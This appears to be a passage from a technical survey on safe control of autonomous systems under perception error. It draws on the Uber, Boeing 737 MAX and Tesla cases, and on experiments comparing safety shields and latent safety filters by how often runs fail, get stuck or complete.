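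On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the sequence that the US National Transportation Safety Board established:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
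| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Because the classification kept changing, the software never established a path for her. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. With the braking strength used in the running example, it would have needed 40 metres to stop, so it had to start braking while it was still at least two seconds away from her at that speed. The sensors had detected her more than three seconds before that point.

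A bound on position errors would not have captured this fault, because the car detected an object but could not predict its path. A shield that predicts an object's motion from its type would have had the same problem. A monitor might have helped, because the changing labels were visible in the system's output, and Dario and colleagues mention label changes among the signs that existing monitors check. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers now use better methods of combining sensors, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

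The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The two sensor faults correspond closely to the constant error and the sudden jump. Indonesian investigators found that the sensor on the first aircraft read about 21 degrees too high because of an earlier miscalibration. Comparing it with the second sensor would have revealed this constant offset, but comparing its own successive readings would not. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, one sensor's reading on the second aircraft rose to about 75 degrees within a second, while the other sensor showed about 15. A check on successive readings could have caught that jump.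 Boeing later changed the function so that it compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

The MCAS accidents show that an automatic safety function can itself cause harm if it acts on a wrong estimate that nothing else checks. MCAS involved no machine learning, however, and the sensor was not the only cause of the accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby list the case among failures that arise largely from unexpected interactions between parts of a system.

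A more recent investigation directly concerns changed conditions. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which requires a supervising driver, after four crashes in visibility reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to assess whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and had not concluded that it can't when it opened the investigation.

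### How a formal driving rule treats sensing errors

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, classifies sensing errors by whether they change a decision. The rules define when a situation is dangerous, such as when the car is too close to the one in front, and how the car must respond. A safety-critical miss occurs when the situation is dangerous but the sensors' estimates make it appear safe. The opposite error, a safety-critical ghost, makes the car brake for no reason. Even a large position error is harmless under this definition if it causes neither.

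To make both errors rare, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a design in which three sensing subsystems judge the situation and the car follows the majority. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$, and any two miss it together at most $c$ times as often as they would if their failures were independent, then

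$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the majority misses the danger}) \le 3cp^2,$$

because there are three pairs of subsystems. With $p$ at one in 100,000 per hour and $c = 1$, the bound is $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, which is below the researchers' target of one in a billion.

Deployment shift can quickly undo this because the bound depends on the square of $p$. If fog makes each subsystem ten times as likely to miss a danger, the bound becomes a hundred times as large, or $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, which is thirty times the target even if the failures remain independent. If the fog affects several sensors at once, $c$ rises as well. The driving rules are still correct in fog, but engineers can't claim the same level of safety unless they have measured $p$ and $c$ in those conditions.

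## How much useful action is lost to caution about perception

Even if the measured error rates stay valid in use, a shield that allows for them will block some safe actions. In Hunt and colleagues' 2020 experiments with simple images, the shield prevented every unsafe action and barely reduced the reward, but its detector was very good. The aircraft-taxiing task is harder because a single camera image often fits several positions that require different steering.

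### More caution on a simulated taxiway

In 2025, Scarbro and colleagues tested their conformal shield on the simulated taxiing robot, which has 15 possible states and must follow the centre line. They divided 5,500 camera images among training, validation, calibration and testing. At each step the robot moves forward and goes straight, left or right, but one time in ten it takes a different action from the one the controller chose. The run ends in failure if the robot leaves the taxiway or turns too far to one side, and it also ends if the robot gets stuck.

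The researchers recorded how often the network produced each set of possible states for each true state. A program then calculated the probabilities of failure, getting stuck and success for runs of up to 30 steps. They varied two settings:

- The confidence level of the predicted sets was 95%, 99% or 99.5%.
- The shield threshold is the probability of staying safe over the next five steps that an action must preserve. They tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

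Raising the confidence level reduced failures but made the predicted sets larger. A larger set is less likely to have an action that is safe in all its states, so the robot got stuck more often. Raising the shield threshold also led to more stuck runs. At 95% confidence, stuck runs rose only slightly and failures fell, which suggests that the shield was removing dangerous actions and not just ending runs early.

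The researchers compared the conformal shield with one that assumes correct perception. The comparison shield permits at least one action in every state, so the robot never gets stuck. The conformal shield generally led to fewer failures, and at 95% confidence it also led to more successes. The two higher confidence levels allowed for more perception error, but the robot got stuck so often that it succeeded less, and it was safer mainly because getting stuck ended its runs.

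### Five shields on four tasks

In April 2026, Scarbro and Mangal published a broader comparison. Its four tasks differ in how many states there are and how many different reports the perception system can give:

| Task | What the agent must avoid | States | Possible reports | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Leaving the taxiway or turning too far | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Obstacles on a 7-by-7 grid | 50 | 3 | 25 |
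| Cart-pole | Dropping the pole or moving the cart too far | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuelling | Obstacles, and running out of fuel away from a station | 344 | 29 | 30 |

The experiments compared five shields: the proposed interval shield, a faster version of it that uses sampled beliefs, a shield that follows a single belief, the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues, and a memoryless shield that estimates the state from the latest report alone. In every task, a neural network trained without a shield proposed the actions, and the shield replaced any it rejected with a random permitted action.

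Scarbro and Mangal ran each combination of shield and setting 200 times. The table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely. For the four shields with an adjustable threshold, they tried nine values from 0.5 to 0.95, and the table uses the one with the fewest failures. Perception was typical, meaning that its error rates were drawn at random from the measured intervals.

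| Shield | Taxiing | Obstacle avoidance | Cart-pole | Refuelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| No memory | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
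| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Too many sets |

In taxiing, the interval shield had fewer failures than the single-belief shield and completed slightly more runs. In obstacle avoidance, it cut failures from 16% to about 6% but also cut completed runs by more than half.

Under worst-case perception, with the most harmful error rates inside the intervals, the interval shield failed in 27% of taxiing runs and got stuck in 34.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 37.5% and got stuck in 14%. In obstacle avoidance, the interval shield failed in 7.5% of runs and got stuck in 78.5%, compared with 12% and 56.5% for the single-belief shield. The single-belief shield failed less often in obstacle avoidance under worst-case perception than under typical perception, probably because the researchers had chosen the error rates that were worst for the interval shield.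 No shield failed in more than 3% of cart-pole runs or 0.5% of refuelling runs.

The interval shield's advantage in taxiing is less certain than it appears in the table. With 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 20% to 32%, compared with 29% to 43% for the single-belief shield. Choosing the best of nine thresholds also favours lucky results. The interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs at a threshold of 0.90 and 34% at the stricter threshold of 0.95, and chance probably explains at least part of that increase.

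Another taxiing experiment varied the width of the error-rate intervals. With worst-case perception and a threshold of 0.90, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. But the interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-belief shield in only 0.5%, so the interval shield completed 53.5% of runs and the single-belief shield completed 70%.

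The simpler single-belief shield also completed more runs than the interval shield when thresholds were chosen to maximise completion. With typical perception, it completed 63% of taxiing runs and 42% of obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the interval shield. But it failed more often, in 36% of taxiing runs and 30% of obstacle runs, compared with 25.5% and 20.5% for the interval shield.

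Some of the interval shield's caution comes from its approximations, not from perception. In 200 taxiing runs, the lowest safety probability it calculated for an action was on average about 0.05 below the lowest that sampling found. Sampling can miss the worst belief, so the true average gap is at most that large. With a threshold of 0.95, a gap of 0.05 could still make the shield unnecessarily block an action whose lowest safety probability is 0.97, because the shield would calculate 0.92.

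### How much each observation reveals

The four tasks differ mainly in how well an observation narrows down the true state. In the cart-pole task, each observation almost identifies the state, so even the shield without memory can determine which actions are safe. Allowing for perception error there sacrifices almost no useful action and brings little benefit.

In obstacle avoidance, the three reports cover 50 states, an average of about 17 each, and states that share a report often need different actions. The aircraft that could be at either edge of the taxiway has the same problem. If both edges are equally likely, turning left and turning right each have a 50% chance of being safe. Any threshold above 0.5 blocks both turns, and a threshold of 0.5 permits both, including the unsafe one.

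Memory can resolve this. If the earlier images and actions make it 97% likely that the agent is at the left edge, a shield with a threshold of 0.95 allows a right turn but blocks a left turn. This is why the agent completed some obstacle runs with belief-tracking shields at their safest settings, but none with the memoryless shield. The support-based shield also has memory, but it blocked almost every taxiing run because it ignores how likely each state is.

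The taxiing example also shows that the number of possible reports is a poor guide. There are as many reports as states, but the network confuses states so often that one report leaves several plausible. Even the interval shield failed in about a quarter of runs, and Scarbro and Mangal point out that a shield can't recover information the sensors never supplied.

In the refuelling task, the reports do not show whether the agent is out of fuel or has crashed. At their safest settings, all the shields that could run got stuck most of the time. But with a threshold of 0.5, the shield without memory completed 97% of runs, failed in 3% and never got stuck. The best result with a single belief was 62%.

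This doesn't mean memory is harmful. The neural network that proposes actions receives the last ten observations and actions, so it may already have been choosing well, and a permissive shield rarely changes its choices. Scarbro and Mangal had removed information from this task because a trained controller solved the original version almost perfectly. Their comparison includes no runs without a shield, so it can't show how much any shield contributed.

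### Low failure rates from agents that stopped

A run that gets stuck ends and can't fail later, so a shield that blocked every action from the start would have a failure rate of zero. The shield without memory came close to this in taxiing, where it had the lowest failure rate of the five shields, at 8.5%, but completed none of its 200 runs. All of its runs that did not get stuck failed, compared with 32% for the interval shield and 42% for the single-belief shield.

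Runs that get stuck also inflate the gap between the interval shield's proved bound and its results. In obstacle avoidance with a threshold of 0.95, the theorem guarantees that about 28% of runs stay safe. About 94% of runs avoided failure, but about 81% of all runs did so by getting stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal compared their shields with the conformal shield in a separate experiment. They kept the taxiing task but took the perception data from the 2025 robot simulation, so the results differ from those in the earlier table. These are the results with typical perception:

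| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval | Threshold 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | Threshold 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield has by far the lowest failure rate, but 86% of the runs that did not get stuck failed. At 95% confidence, the aircraft always had a permitted action, but three quarters of runs failed. The shield uses neither earlier observations nor the probabilities of the states in its prediction set, so it has little basis for choosing between these extremes.

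The estimated differences between the belief-based shields in this experiment are less precise than those in the main comparison. Scarbro and Mangal report 200 runs for every entry, but their confidence intervals for these shields are as wide as 100 runs would produce.

### When stopping is itself safe

How bad it is to get stuck depends on what happens next. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, going straight, halting or alerting a human operator, but they did not model any of these. Suppose that a share $f$ of runs fail, a share $s$ get stuck, and the fallback leads to an accident with probability $q$. The total share of accidents is then

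$$f + qs.$$

In obstacle avoidance, this gives $5.5 + 80.5q$ per cent for the interval shield and $16 + 52.5q$ per cent for the single-belief shield, where $q$ is the probability that the fallback causes an accident. The interval shield is safer only if $q$ is below 37.5%. In taxiing, the shield without memory is safer than the interval shield if $q$ is below about 24%, even though it never completes a run. A designer choosing a shield therefore has to decide how much a completed run is worth, as well as compare accident rates.

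In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, published in November 2026, Mootz and colleagues give a condition under which a fallback such as braking is safe. Let $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_H$ be the states that the system passes through during $H$ steps of the fallback, starting from $x = x_0$. The system can recover from every state in the set

$$C = \{\, x : x_0, \ldots, x_H \notin F \text{ and } x_H \in T \,\},$$

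where $F$ contains the failures and $T$ is a set of failure-free states that the system never leaves while the fallback continues. For a car that brakes, $T$ might contain the states in which it is parked away from any obstacle.

If the system is in $C$ and uses the fallback for one step, it is still in $C$, because the remaining steps follow the path that was already safe and the extra step at the end stays inside $T$. Stopping is therefore safe if the agent can brake without hitting anything and standing still afterwards is safe.

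A shield that runs out of permitted actions does not ensure either condition. It may run out of them when the car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. Some systems cannot stand still safely. A drone falls if it switches off its motors, and a pole on a cart topples if the cart stops correcting its balance. The proof by Mootz and colleagues also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so it doesn't cover a parked car that another driver might hit.

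A stationary car can also endanger others. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, called on developers to address a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its letter, quoted in Reuters' *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (2026), describes cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to recognise flashing lights and flares. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain could also block an ambulance, though the letter does not attribute the blocking to excessive caution, and some of the incidents suggest perception failures instead.

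### Safe actions that a learned filter refuses

Latent safety filters can be too cautious as well, because they must refuse a safe action if a situation in which it is unsafe has the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues measure how often this happens. They group recorded steps with similar latent states and actions into cells and label each step as safe or as a hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe steps and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

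$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j \,:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

the share of safe steps that have at least one hazard in their cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least this share of the safe steps.

Suppose one cell contains 40 safe steps and no hazards, a second contains 50 safe steps and one hazard, and a third contains 10 safe steps and 20 hazards. The overlap is 60%, mostly because of the single hazard in the second cell. If the filter may accept one of the 21 hazards, it can allow the second cell and refuse only 10% of the safe steps.

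The researchers tested three filters on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block stands at a random position and appears only in the camera images, while other sensors give the ball's position and speed. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. One filter uses the latent state of an ordinary world model, and another uses a world model also trained to predict the safety labels. The third uses a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

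| Result | Ordinary world model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs stopped short of a reachable goal | 61% | 68% | 22% |

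Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder reduced these shares to 6% and 1%, so the filter prevented most collisions in this task without reducing the number of goals reached.

The filter on the ordinary world model refused almost twice as many safe actions but accepted about five times as many of the hazards caused by the block. Its encoder had discarded the block's position, and being more cautious overall did not make up for the missing information. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, with the same action safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. This filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. The filter on the ordinary world model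 still met the 2% target for overall hazard rate because most hazards did not involve the block.

A poor encoder causes a greater loss of safe actions as the limit on accepted hazards gets stricter. When the filters could accept only 0.2% of hazards, the one on the ordinary world model rejected 67% of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder rejected 28%. With a limit of 20%, all three filters rejected about 4%.

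The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how many safe actions a trained filter will refuse, because the filter can make different decisions within a cell.

Mootz and colleagues note that their results come from one environment and one world model. The separate encoder also used a different type of network and a much smaller latent state, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from separate training. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and the researchers have not extended it to the actions a planner proposes.

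### What small simulations can show

Small tasks are enough to disprove general claims. The cart-pole results show that an agent can allow for perception error and still act usefully, and the taxiing results show that a shield backed by a strong theorem can be unusable. Because the experiments tested the shields with the same controller and simulated errors, they can also help explain why one shield does better than another.

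The percentages don't carry over to real vehicles. Only the main taxiing comparison used error data from a real taxiing perception system. The cart-pole network was deliberately poor, and the researchers invented the error rates for obstacle avoidance and refuelling. The taxiway model has only five positions from side to side, so confusing two neighbouring positions is a large error. A finer model would allow smaller corrections and might leave the agent stuck less often, but it would have more states, and the interval shield was already too slow for the 82 states of the cart-pole task.

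The simulations may also favour shields with memory, because the simulated perception errors were independent at each step, whereas real errors can persist from one image to the next.

However, the controller in the 2026 comparison had trained without a shield, so it could not learn to avoid situations where it would get stuck. An agent trained with the shield might complete more runs, but Scarbro and Mangal did not test this.
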